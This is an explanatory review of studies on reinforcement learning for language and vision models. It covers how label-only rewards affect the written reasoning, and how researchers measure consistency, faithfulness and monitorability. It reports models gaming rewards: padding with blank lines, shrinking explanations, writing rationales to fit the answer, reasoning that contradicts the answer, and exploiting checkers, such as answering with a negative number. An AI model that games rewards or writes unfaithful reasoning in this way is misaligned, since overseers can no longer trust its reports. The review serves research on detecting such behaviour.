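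BLEU-4 alone also worked as a reward for Guo and colleagues, which is surprising because the score contains no medical knowledge. To find out why, they sampled four reports for each of 2,130 X-rays and calculated each report's advantage under BLEU-4 and under CheXpert F1. Before reinforcement learning, the two advantages had the same sign 75.6% of the time, so rewarding BLEU-4 usually pushed the model toward clinically better reports. Training directly on CheXpert F1 collapsed early because its scores varied too much between reports on the same X-ray.

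These rewards score only the finished report. They don't score any reasoning the model writes first, as in the RadVLM version that "thinks" before it reports. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, ARIVE, whose rewards cover both. ARIVE inspects regions of the X-ray one at a time, writes an interpretation of each and then composes the report. One reward uses CheXbert to score the findings in the reasoning, and another does the same for the report. A third uses RadGraph, and a fourth checks whether the model selected the right regions.

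None of these rewards pays for agreement between the reasoning and the report, so Huang and colleagues could use agreement as a held-out check. They extracted the 14 findings from each and calculated F1 between them on 142 test cases, with these results:

| Training | Agreement, pooled over findings | Agreement, averaged over the 14 categories | Accuracy of final report, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
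| worked examples only | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.472 |
| examples, then all four rewards | 0.945 | 0.887 | 0.505 |
| without the reward on reasoning | 0.894 | 0.782 | 0.481 |
| without the CheXbert reward on the report | 0.929 | 0.911 | 0.463 |
| without the RadGraph reward | 0.922 | 0.730 | 0.485 |

Removing the reward on the reasoning reduced agreement on both measures, so scoring the intermediate text helped keep it consistent with the report. But the category average was already 0.894 before reinforcement learning, so on that measure the reward mostly prevented a loss that the other rewards would have caused. With only 142 cases, a few examples of a rare finding can also change that average a lot.

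Of the five runs, the one without the CheXbert reward on the report had the highest category average for agreement but the least accurate final reports. Huang and colleagues would have chosen this run's model if they had selected by that average alone.

The evaluation of ARIVE also shows that reports can follow closely from their reasoning and still need substantial correction. Among 597 claims from 100 ARIVE reports, a language model rated 95.8% as fully supported by the preceding reasoning and two as contradicted by it. In a separate sample of 100 cases, a radiologist who didn't know where each report came from judged that 50% of ARIVE's reports needed at most minor edits, compared with 81% of the reports written by radiologists.

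### Shrinking explanations in content moderation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether posts and accounts break the company's policies. The model reads the policy and the content, works through the policy step by step, and writes its decision as true or false in a JSON field. When the reward depended only on whether the decision matched the reference label, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Many became a few empty phrases followed by "True" or "False", and accuracy soon stopped improving.

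The update rule may be one reason the text shrank even though the reward didn't depend on length. Standard GRPO averages the update over the words in each output, so if a 50-word answer and a 250-word answer are both right, each word of the short one gets five times as much weight. This favours shorter correct answers. Liu and colleagues changed how they normalised the rewards to reduce this sort of bias, but they don't separate its effect from that of the reward. They had also set the drift penalty to zero because accuracy was better without it, so nothing pulled the explanations back to their original length.

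The shorter explanations also distorted a measure of quality. Liu and colleagues used a language-model judge and a specialised detector to look for factual errors in the explanations, and found fewer as training went on. They attribute most of the improvement to length, because an explanation with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, an explanation with ten claims contains at least one error 65% of the time, while one with two claims does so 19% of the time. The measure can therefore improve even if the model's understanding of the policy doesn't. An error rate per claim would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't penalise an explanation for leaving out the main point.

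Training on worked examples first prevented the messiest outputs but led to a different fault. Models that went straight into reinforcement learning drifted off topic and broke instructions. Models that began with examples kept their tidy step-by-step format, but more of their explanations contained false claims about the policy or the content. Liu and colleagues describe these as plausible rationales written to fit the label. Their measurements support the part about false claims. Whether the model had settled on the label before it wrote the rationale is a question about faithfulness, and the judge's scores can't answer it. (They use "faithfulness" for something else, namely following instructions.)

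Their remedy was a reward that gave equal weight to choosing the right label, using the right format, keeping the explanation within a target length range, and meeting a rubric. For the rubric, a language model or a human annotator answers questions such as whether the reasoning correctly compares two profile pictures.

The results for one task, measured by F1 on the label with 95% intervals in parentheses where the source gives a range, were as follows:

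| Reward | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| label and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| plus length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| plus length and rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

Liu and colleagues don't state the confidence level of these intervals, so 95% is an assumption based on convention. The length reward alone did not improve the first model. The rubric gave the larger and more consistent gain, but the intervals overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

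Another limitation is that these figures show better decisions but not how long or how accurate the explanations were after the repair. The better decisions suggest that sound reasoning helps the model find the right label. The rubric score kept rising after the label score had levelled off, but the rubric was part of the reward, and training raises the reward whether or not the explanations improve.

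Adding the four parts can also give a wrong label a higher score than a right one. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a right label in the right format with an empty explanation scores 0.5, while a wrong label with a well-formatted explanation of the right length that satisfies the rubric scores 0.75. A good rubric should mark down reasoning that leads to the wrong decision, but the problem remains if the judge gives fluent arguments high scores even when they are wrong.

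### Filler and well-formed tables in chart reading

A length reward can also produce bad text. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions about charts. Each output contains the chart type, a JSON table reconstructing the chart's data, step-by-step reasoning and an answer. The reward included a point for keeping the output between 150 and 400 tokens.

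Some models met this length requirement by writing runs of blank lines or repeating the same step several times. This happened mostly early in training and could end in a collapse from which the model never recovered. Sinha and colleagues changed the reward to give half a point for reaching 100 tokens and the full point only above 150, so that the model could lengthen its reasoning gradually. They also withheld the length reward from outputs with more than five line breaks in a row.

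The second rule catches blank lines but not repeated steps. Another part of the reward may discourage repetition, because it measures how similar the model's steps are in meaning to reference steps. Sinha and colleagues don't say how often filler appeared or compare runs with and without each fix, so their account shows that the problem can occur but not which change solved it.

They also rewarded tables that a program could parse. A table earned 0.5 points for being valid JSON and 0.5 for containing the keys "columns" and "rows", on top of up to 2 points for correct headers and cells. A well-formed table full of wrong numbers could therefore earn as much as a correct final answer. The risk is limited because once every rollout in a group contains a well-formed table, that point no longer affects the update, and only the table's contents can.

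Even so, the tables didn't reliably improve. Sinha and colleagues compared the trained model with the original model prompted to write out its reasoning. Table error is the share of missing headers plus the share of wrong cells, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Test set | Answer accuracy, original → trained | Table error, original → trained | Unsupported numbers in the steps, original → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
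| ChartQA | 73.1% → 84.6% | 0.46 → 0.49 | 15% → 10% |
| PlotQA | 52.7% → 78.7% | 0.65 → 1.03 | 12% → 8% |
| ChartFC | 69.2% → 77.6% | 0.65 → 0.20 | 18% → 13% |
| EvoChart | 29.6% → 53.4% | 0.99 → 1.22 | 31% → 18% |
| ChartQAPro | 15.8% → 28.4% | 0.72 → 1.03 | 46% → 34% |

Answers became more accurate on all five test sets, but the tables got worse on four of them, even though training rewarded accurate tables. Reinforcement learning may not have caused the decline, because training on worked examples alone had produced even larger table errors on PlotQA, EvoChart and ChartQAPro. The reference tables for EvoChart and ChartQAPro came from a larger model, although its tables agreed closely with human ones in a check of 200 charts.

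The tables got worse, but the share of unsupported numbers in the steps fell on every test set. A number counts as supported if it is within 5% of any cell in the reference table. This test is lenient, since a value from the wrong line on the chart would pass. But if the numbers in the steps did improve, the model may be reading values straight from the chart and filling in the table separately. An auditor who checked the table would then be checking figures that the answer didn't depend on.

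## How often the reasoning and the answer disagree

Reports of individual training runs show that text can get worse while labels improve, but not how common this is. Several research groups have tried to measure it by training a model in the usual way, collecting its outputs and asking a second language model whether the reasoning in each output leads to the answer given. The inconsistency rate is the share of outputs that fail this check. The main audits all cover models that read images, reason between tags and put their answer in a separate tag or box.

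### The CORA audit

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) audited four open vision-language models from the Qwen family, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model with GRPO on spatial questions about images, mathematics problems with figures, and puzzles in which part of a visual pattern is missing. The reward depended only on the format and the correctness of the answer. They had versions of each model from early, middle and late in training answer the training questions, which produced about 719,000 usable outputs. They also ran the fully trained models on five public test sets.

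GPT-5 judged each output by extracting the reasoning's conclusion and the tagged answer, then comparing the two. It returned "Yes" if they meant the same thing, "No" if they differed and "None" if either was missing. Cao and colleagues count both "No" and "None" as inconsistent.

In one of their examples, the question is whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. The model reasons that the cone looks smaller, so the trailer must be closer. But its answer tag contains "traffic cone", which is correct.

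Disagreement turned up across the models and tasks, persisted throughout training and often became more common as training went on. After training, the inconsistency rates on the test sets were as follows:

| Model | CVBench (spatial) | MathVision | MathVista | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8% | 47.0% | 74.9% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6% | 10.8% | 16.1% | 30.2% | 16.5% |
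| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4% | 25.5% | 10.1% | 32.7% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1% | 15.8% | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.5% |

The rates are generally lower for spatial questions than for mathematics and puzzles. Cao and colleagues attribute this to spatial questions requiring fewer steps, since a model can often read the answer directly from the image. The difference is sometimes small, and the 3B model had a slightly lower rate on MathVista than on the spatial test.

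The 2B model got 51% of the PuzzleVQA answers right, yet GPT-5 found no output whose reasoning supported its answer. The likely reason is that the reasoning rarely reached a conclusion. According to the judge's instructions for the puzzle training data, the reasoning is often short and may not name any of the options, and Cao and colleagues suggest that small models write incomplete or vacuous reasoning. The 100% inconsistency rate would then mostly reflect missing conclusions rather than contradictions. Cao and colleagues don't report "No" and "None" separately, so this can't be checked from their table.

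When the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the reasoning. In a more detailed breakdown, 16.5% of the larger Qwen2.5 model's outputs on PuzzleVQA were inconsistent, 12.9% with a right answer and 3.6% with a wrong one. The answer was therefore right in 78% of the inconsistent outputs, and the reasoning could have been right in at most the other 22%. A label-only reward would be expected to produce this pattern, because it improves the answer without changing the reasoning. But the treatment of missing conclusions also favors the answer in this comparison, because reasoning without a conclusion can't be counted as right.

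The audit has no inconsistency rates from before training, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was already there. *CORA* also proposes a reward for consistency, but the rates in the table come from models trained without that reward.

### Right answers with unsupported reasoning

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, did measure the starting model. They also separated two kinds of inconsistent output, because a contradiction above a wrong answer does less to inflate a model's apparent ability than one above a right answer. Besides the inconsistency rate, they report the correct-but-inconsistent rate, which is the share of all outputs that have a right answer and reasoning that doesn't support it. Subtracting this from accuracy gives what they call reliability-conditioned accuracy:

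reliability-conditioned accuracy = accuracy − correct-but-inconsistent rate

Suppose the X-ray model processes 500 images and fills in the field correctly for 400. A judge finds 70 records in which the report and the field disagree, and the field is right in 50 of them. Accuracy is 80%, the inconsistency rate is 14%, the correct-but-inconsistent rate is 10%, and reliability-conditioned accuracy is 70%. After more training, the model gets 430 fields right, but 90 of those have contradictory reports. The number of records with a correct field and a matching report therefore falls from 350 to 340. Accuracy rises to 86%, while reliability-conditioned accuracy falls to 68%.

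"Reliability" is a generous name for this, because the measure doesn't test whether the reasoning is true or faithful.

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is also in the CORA audit, on ViRL, a collection of image questions. They compared a label-only reward with three that added a score for the reasoning. The first used a process reward model that marked each step true or false and averaged the marks. The second used a language-model judge that scored each output's reasoning from 0 to 1. In the third, the same judge ranked all the rollouts that answered a given question correctly.

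In the ranking, each rollout gets one point for every rollout below it and half a point for every tie. This total is divided by the number of other rollouts in the group, and the group's average is then subtracted. If four rollouts have the right answer and the judge ranks one best, two equal and one worst, the adjustments are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. A right answer earns 1, so the worst of the four still gets 0.5, while a rollout with a wrong answer gets 0. Good reasoning therefore can't make up for a wrong answer, although it can if a developer simply adds the reasoning and answer scores.

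Jia and colleagues tested each trained model on 500 questions from each of five test sets. The last column below is the correct-but-inconsistent rate divided by accuracy, which gives the share of correct answers that the reasoning did not support.

| Reward | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Reliability-conditioned accuracy | Share of right answers without support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% | 3.5% |
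| label only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% | 11.6% |
| plus process reward model | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% | 4.7% |
| plus individual scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% | 2.8% |
| plus ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% | 2.1% |

Training on the label alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but the share of outputs with a correct answer that contradicted the reasoning rose by 4.5 points, so the share that were both correct and consistent hardly changed. Across all outputs, the rate of contradiction rose from about 5% to 19%. An earlier study, *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025), also used a judge and found that answers contradicted the reasoning more often after GRPO training.

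Most of the damage from the label-only reward came late in training. Reliability-conditioned accuracy peaked at about 51.2% between steps 20 and 30 and then fell to 47.4% by step 140, while ordinary accuracy ended higher than it began, so a developer watching only ordinary accuracy would have kept training. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about half of the gap between the label-only run and the ranking run without changing the reward, but the developer would have needed a held-out consistency check to find the peak.

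The process reward model kept inconsistency from growing much, but accuracy ended almost where it started. Jia and colleagues think this model scored reasoning poorly when it differed from its training examples. The two rewards based on a language-model judge did better on both consistency and accuracy, but part of their advantage may come from how consistency was measured. The judge that supplied the rewards was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and Jia and colleagues don't name the model that measured consistency. If that was also gpt-oss-20b, the model being trained may have learned to write reasoning that this judge accepts.

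Question format affected the inconsistency rate less than the reward did. On multiple-choice questions, label-only training raised the rate from 5.9% to 20.4%, usually because the model reasoned its way to one option and then boxed the letter of another. On open-ended questions, which have no option letters, the rate still rose from 1.8% to 14.7%.

The results depended heavily on the training data. Jia and colleagues also trained the model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems without images. Tested on the same image questions, this model was more accurate than the starting model (52.0% against 49.1%) and less often inconsistent (3.4% against 5.0%). So reinforcement learning doesn't always make the reasoning and the answer disagree more often. One possible explanation is that the model can rarely get a multi-step sum right without working it out, so the reward favours answers that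 follow from the working. With a four-option image question, the model may have more ways to reach the right answer without relying on its written reasoning. But the two datasets also differ in difficulty and subject, and Jia and colleagues don't present the comparison as a clean test of images against text.

In the same comparison, the model trained on ViRL ended with an inconsistency rate of 8.2%, compared with 19% in the main experiment. Jia and colleagues describe both figures as coming from the end of training from the same starting model, and they don't explain the difference. The rate rose from its starting level both times, but the size of the increase is much less certain than it would seem from a single run.

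### A measure based on advantages

*GRPO-MA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures inconsistency without reading the text. Its training method samples several answers for each piece of reasoning. In the X-ray case, the model would write four reports and fill in the field four times for each, giving 16 labels. Each label gets an advantage based on how its reward compares with those of the other labels. Each report gets an advantage based on how the average reward of its four labels compares with the averages of the other reports. A report and a label count as inconsistent if one advantage is positive and the other is negative. This happened in 25.65% of pairs when the model predicted the path of a robot arm and in 24.83% when it drew boxes around objects.

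This measures how much the reward varies among answers that follow the same text. Suppose half of all 16 labels are right, and one report is followed by three right labels and one wrong one. The report's advantage is positive and the wrong label's is negative, so that pair counts as inconsistent. Now suppose another report describes a pneumothorax, but the model follows it with "absent" all four times, and "absent" is right. All of these advantages are positive, so none of the four records counts as inconsistent, even though the label contradicts the report in each.

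The rate of sign disagreement is also on a different scale from the rate found by a judge that compares meanings. If rewards were random draws from a bell curve, unrelated to the reasoning, the signs would disagree about 35% of the time with four texts and four answers per text. This is below 50% because each answer counts towards its own text's average. A sign disagreement rate of 25% is therefore closer to chance than it first appears, whereas the judge's rate has no such ceiling.

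The prompts rule out a direct comparison too. For both tasks, Wang and colleagues told the model not to put any answer or conclusion in its reasoning. Under the CORA rules, GPT-5 would have to return "None" for an output that obeyed this instruction, and so count it as inconsistent. Wang and colleagues also object to an earlier method that rewards consistency, because it is hard to judge whether reasoning agrees with the coordinates of a box. Their own measure is useful for showing that a single answer is a noisy guide to the quality of the reasoning before it, but it can't be averaged with the judges' figures or used to check them.

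### Missing answers and mistaken judges

The judge-based audits also differ in what they count. Jia and colleagues exclude outputs with no valid answer from the inconsistency rate, while under the CORA rules a missing answer or conclusion counts as a disagreement. Both choices are defensible. A report that reaches no conclusion lacks label-text consistency, but running out of space before answering is a different fault from self-contradiction.

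For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVision, the main results in *CORA* give an inconsistency rate of 15.8%, but a breakdown of the same model's outputs elsewhere in the paper adds up to 60.7%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though its other figures suggest that the two percentages refer to different sets of outputs. It reports that 27.2% of the consistent outputs were right. If 84.2% of all outputs were consistent, as the lower rate implies, at least 22.9% of all answers would have to be right, but the reported accuracy is only 13.0%. Perhaps the lower rate excludes outputs without a readable answer and the higher one includes them. Cao and colleagues limited responses in the mathematics runs to 512 tokens, which could have left many unfinished.

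Small changes in the judge's instructions can change whether an output counts as consistent. For the training-stage outputs, *CORA* told GPT-5 to accept a conclusion that wasn't among the listed options, so if the reasoning and the answer both gave 45 when the options were 40 and 50, they counted as consistent. For the test sets, GPT-5 had to return "None" unless the reasoning explicitly committed to a listed option, so the same output would count as inconsistent. The rates during training and on the test sets are therefore not strictly comparable. The puzzle instructions also required "orange" and "light orange" to count as different colours, which makes sense when both are options but penalises loose wording when they aren't.

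Cao and colleagues don't report checking GPT-5's verdicts against human ones. Jia and colleagues inspected some of their judge's mistakes by hand and found two recurring kinds. Sometimes the options appeared only in the image, so the text-only judge couldn't match the shape described in the reasoning to option C. In other cases, the model gave a provisional answer and then revised it in a few words, but the judge treated the earlier answer as the conclusion. Both mistakes make the inconsistency rate too high. The second also closely resembles a fault that Jia and colleagues describe as common on open-ended questions, in which the model derives one result and boxes another without a new derivation. Judge error could therefore account for some of the increase on those questions, but Jia and colleagues don't give an error rate that would show how much.

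Judges can also be too lenient. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of a set of answers when it saw them alone and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning, although its reported error rates imply that only about 36% were right. That judge was deciding whether answers were correct, not whether they matched their reasoning, and it is much weaker than GPT-5. Still, if fluent reasoning also makes a judge more lenient about agreement, an audit will miss contradictions. Both audits had the judge write down the two conclusions before comparing them, which should help because a reader can check each step.

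A judge may also change its verdict when it assesses the same output again. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a test in which the same judge assessed 200 outputs twice. It changed its verdict on whether the reasoning contained false premises for 16 outputs (8%). Many of the changes cancelled out, so the share it found free of false premises fell only from 22.5% to 18.5%. Random changes like these do more harm when a single verdict is used as the reward for an output than when an audit averages thousands of verdicts.

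A judge's assessment also depends on whether it is asked to score a single answer or compare several. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges' scores for single answers often conflicted with their choices between pairs. GPT-5-Chat was more consistent than most but still did poorly on the harder questions. When Jia and colleagues repeated their own reward scoring four times on the same outputs, rankings had an average variance of 0.016, against 0.026 for individual scores. This is only weak evidence that the rankings were better, because a judge that rated every group a tie would have zero variance.

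Judge errors distort low inconsistency rates the most. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real disagreements and wrongly flags 5% of consistent outputs. If the true inconsistency rate is 5%, the judge will report about 9%, nearly twice the true rate. If the true rate is 20%, it will report 22%. The single-digit rates for spatial questions could therefore be largely false alarms. However, constant error rates can't explain a rise from 5% to 19% during training, and would slightly understate it. The rise would be misleading only if training changed the outputs so that the judge erred more often, for instance by making last-minute corrections more common.

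### From small open models to frontier models

Cao et al., Jia et al. and Wang et al. all used Qwen vision-language models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Models from one family share much of their design and training data, so four of them provide less independent evidence than four from different developers would. The frontier systems of 2026 are far more capable, and their developers may use quite different rewards and training data, so the percentages in the tables are not estimates for those systems.

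The studies suggest that larger models are inconsistent less often. In the CORA audit, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL had a lower inconsistency rate than the 3B version on all five test sets, with the largest differences on the puzzles. Jia and colleagues likewise found that the 7B model started with fewer correct-but-inconsistent outputs than the 3B model, but the rate rose in both under a label-only reward. Two sizes are too few to predict how models many times larger would behave.

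A label-only reward doesn't constrain the text of a model of any size, but the fault may appear differently in more capable models. They are less likely to leave out the conclusion or box the wrong letter, so their inconsistency rate could be close to zero. They could also be better at writing reasoning to fit an answer they reached in some other way, which a judge would count as consistent. Truncation tests, which involve cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the answer changes, can catch cases that would be missed by comparing the reasoning's conclusion with the answer.

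## Tests of whether the text supports or drives the answer

In truncation tests and related experiments, researchers change the text, or what a model gets alongside it, and see whether the answer changes. Cutting the text short shows whether the model that wrote it needed it to reach its answer. Giving the text to a second model without the question shows whether the text contains enough to reach an answer. The audits, by contrast, may pass reasoning that states the right conclusion with hardly any argument.

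In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, published in April 2026, a team based mainly at Stanford University applied both tests to models trained on labels alone. Both tests predate the paper.

### Earlier tests

An explanation makes a model simulatable if it helps an observer predict what the model will answer. But an explanation like "so the answer is B" lets anyone predict the answer without explaining it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They trained a second model, the simulator, to predict the first model's answers, and measured how much more accurate it was with the explanation than with the question alone. They then separated the explanations that revealed the answer on their own from those that didn't, and averaged the gain within each group. The final score is the mean of the two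 averages.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations reveal the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy by 10 points, while the other 20 raise it by 30 points. The ordinary average gain is 14 points, but the adjusted score is 20 because it weights the two groups equally. Hase and colleagues don't treat leaking the answer as a fault in itself. In the two datasets they used, about 85% and 97% of the human-written explanations revealed the answer.

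A model could still write an informative explanation after settling on its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by interrupting the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant after each sentence and making it answer. This changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, so it had little need to reason about them. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning gave broadly similar results, and larger models relied on their reasoning less on most tasks. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, which is evidence against the model hiding information in the wording.

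Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested how well people could judge a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, its solutions got longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to judge solutions, and rewarded the large model for correct solutions that the small one found convincing. They also trained the large model to write convincing wrong solutions, which the small one learned to detect. After this training, people could judge the solutions the large model wrote when asked for correct ones about as well as those from before training, but the model was less accurate than one trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues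 call this loss a "legibility tax".

### Causal importance

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning. If the reasoning has T tokens, the Stanford researchers keep only the first k, force the model to answer, and record p_k, the probability it gives to its original answer. They do this for every k and compare each result with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning:

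CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 when the two probabilities of the original answer are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a box holds 23 rows of 17 pencils, and the model works out that there are 391. For simplicity, we cut the reasoning at four points instead of after every token. If the probability of 391 at these points is 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the divergences are 1, 0.76, 0.31 and 0, and CIR is about 0.52. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1, CIR is about 0.04, because 391 was already very likely at the first cut.

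A high CIR doesn't mean that the reasoning is good, or even that it supports the answer. CIR would be high for a model that used a report of a pneumothorax as a private cue for entering "absent", even though a doctor would take the report to mean the opposite.

A low CIR can be harmless, since a model may already know the answer to an easy question, but it can also be a sign of cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used a similar test to detect reward hacking. They cut off the model's reasoning at several points, forced it to answer at each one, and measured how much reward those answers earned. A model that has found a loophole can earn the reward early, so they flagged outputs whose forced answers earned more reward than the model's did on average before training.

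In one experiment, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. The trained model worked through a counting problem, concluded that there were 115,200 arrangements and answered −115,200. A language model that looked for cheating in the reasoning did badly on such cases, but the truncation test detected them because the answers the trained model was forced to give early were already negative. Comparing the conclusion with the answer would also have caught the minus sign, but not the cheating in another example, where the prompt contained the answer disguised as a problem number and the model made a mistake in its working that led to that answer.

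### Sufficiency

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether the reasoning leads to a clear answer without the question. The Stanford researchers first delete the trained model's answer wherever it appears word for word in the reasoning. They then give the remaining text, t′, to a second model, the verifier, once with the question q and once without it. If v stands for the verifier's answer, then

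SR = 1 if v(q, t′) = v(t′), and 0 otherwise

The main experiments used GPT-4o mini as the verifier, with instructions to follow the reasoning exactly, use no outside knowledge and reply "no answer found" if it couldn't reach an answer.

In the pencil problem, suppose the reasoning is "20 × 17 = 340, 3 × 17 = 51, 340 + 51 = 391". After the deletion, it ends with "340 + 51 =". The verifier should answer 391 with or without the question, so SR is 1. If the reasoning is only "multiply the number of rows by the number in each row", the verifier may get 391 with the question but can't without it, so SR is 0.

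Deleting exact matches of the answer from the text prevents a text that contains only "the answer is 391" from passing, but it leaves other wordings in place. For example, if the field's value is "absent", the report can still contain "no pneumothorax".

The formula compares the verifier's two answers with each other but doesn't compare either one with the trained model's label. In the original X-ray record, the report describes a pneumothorax, so the verifier should answer "present" both times. SR is then 1, even though the field is marked "absent". A label-text check must also compare v(t′) with the label, as a blind checker does.

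Taken literally, the formula also gives 1 if the verifier replies "no answer found" both times. The study's near-zero scores for vague reasoning suggest that such cases were rare or that the researchers excluded them. The researchers describe SR as permissive because reasoning can pass without including every necessary step, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Using GPT-4.1 mini as the verifier made little difference, as its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the original ones, but both verifiers come from OpenAI.

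### Results of training on the answer alone

The experiments used Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles and exercises with programs that grade the answers. The Stanford researchers chose 40 tasks, mostly ones that Qwen2.5-3B could already sometimes solve, and trained the model on each with GRPO and an outcome reward.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. So training on the label made the reasoning less useful on about half of the tasks. Tasks with higher scores before training tended to have higher scores afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. This fits the argument that, under a label-only reward, much of the text still depends on how the model wrote before training.

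Some of the reasoning became little more than a restatement of the task. For a small sudoku, the trained model wrote that it would make sure each row, column and block contained every digit once, and then gave its answer. On another number puzzle, a Llama model eventually wrote "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer immediately, to test whether such reasoning improved accuracy. On tasks where the reasoning model had finished training with both CIR and SR below 0.15, it was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the immediate-answer model. On tasks where at least one score was high, it was 18 points more accurate. This comparison is the study's strongest evidence that low scores identify dispensable text, because it uses separate training runs rather than another measurement of the same outputs.

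Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. A likely reason is that the model couldn't solve these problems without working them out, so rewarding correct answers also rewarded useful reasoning.

Reasoning can support the right answer and still be false. One of the MATH questions asks for the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, which is a tilted square with an area of 4.5. In the study's example, the trained model instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. A verifier that followed this reasoning would reach the right answer, so the output could pass both the sufficiency test and the label check even though the shape is wrong.

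### Expert examples and extra rewards

The Stanford researchers tried two ways of improving the text. For the first, they picked eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero and had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write worked solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, leaving out the final answers, and then ran the usual training on labels. The approximate scores at the end were as follows:

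| Expert solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even a few examples had a large effect on SR, which suggests that the model could already write clearer reasoning but had no incentive to do so. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The examples also taught the model how to solve the tasks, so this gain doesn't show that clearer text makes a model more accurate.

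The second method needed no expert solutions. The researchers added either CIR or SR to the label reward:

reward = label score + α × SR, or reward = label score + β × CIR

A weight of 1 worked best for both the CIR and SR rewards. Training on either measure generally raised the other as well, while accuracy stayed close to that of label-only training. Three extra runs with the CIR reward at a weight of 0.8 also ended at similar accuracy, although they learned more slowly at first. The researchers did not repeat the SR runs because of the cost of calling the verifier.

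Because this reward is a sum, with a weight of 1 a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning gets the same reward as a right answer with insufficient reasoning. The extra rewards also gave the model no new information about the task and didn't reliably improve accuracy where it had started near zero.

A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, since the verifier would then have the question in both conditions. To check for this, the researchers defined a stricter measure, SR–, which removes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. SR– also rose when they trained with the extra rewards, so copying doesn't explain the whole improvement in SR.

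The trained models wrote more concrete steps and calculations, but these weren't always sound. In one example from the runs with extra rewards, a model had to count the ones in the binary form of a number. It wrote out a binary number containing 8 ones and then said there were 16. A reader can check this reasoning more easily than a vague plan, but it doesn't support the answer.

### A second team's results

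Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, used the same two measures as extra rewards and got less encouraging results. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on two kinds of Reasoning Gym puzzle, then tested it on new puzzles of those kinds and on five kinds not used in training. They gave the extra rewards only to correct answers. The table's last column comes from a separate test, in which they put a hint in the prompt and, when the hint changed the answer, counted how often the reasoning acknowledged it.

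| Reward | Accuracy, familiar puzzles | Accuracy, unfamiliar puzzles | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 2.0% | 37.0% | 20.2% |
| label only | 34.5% | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| plus CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| plus SR | 31.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| plus CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

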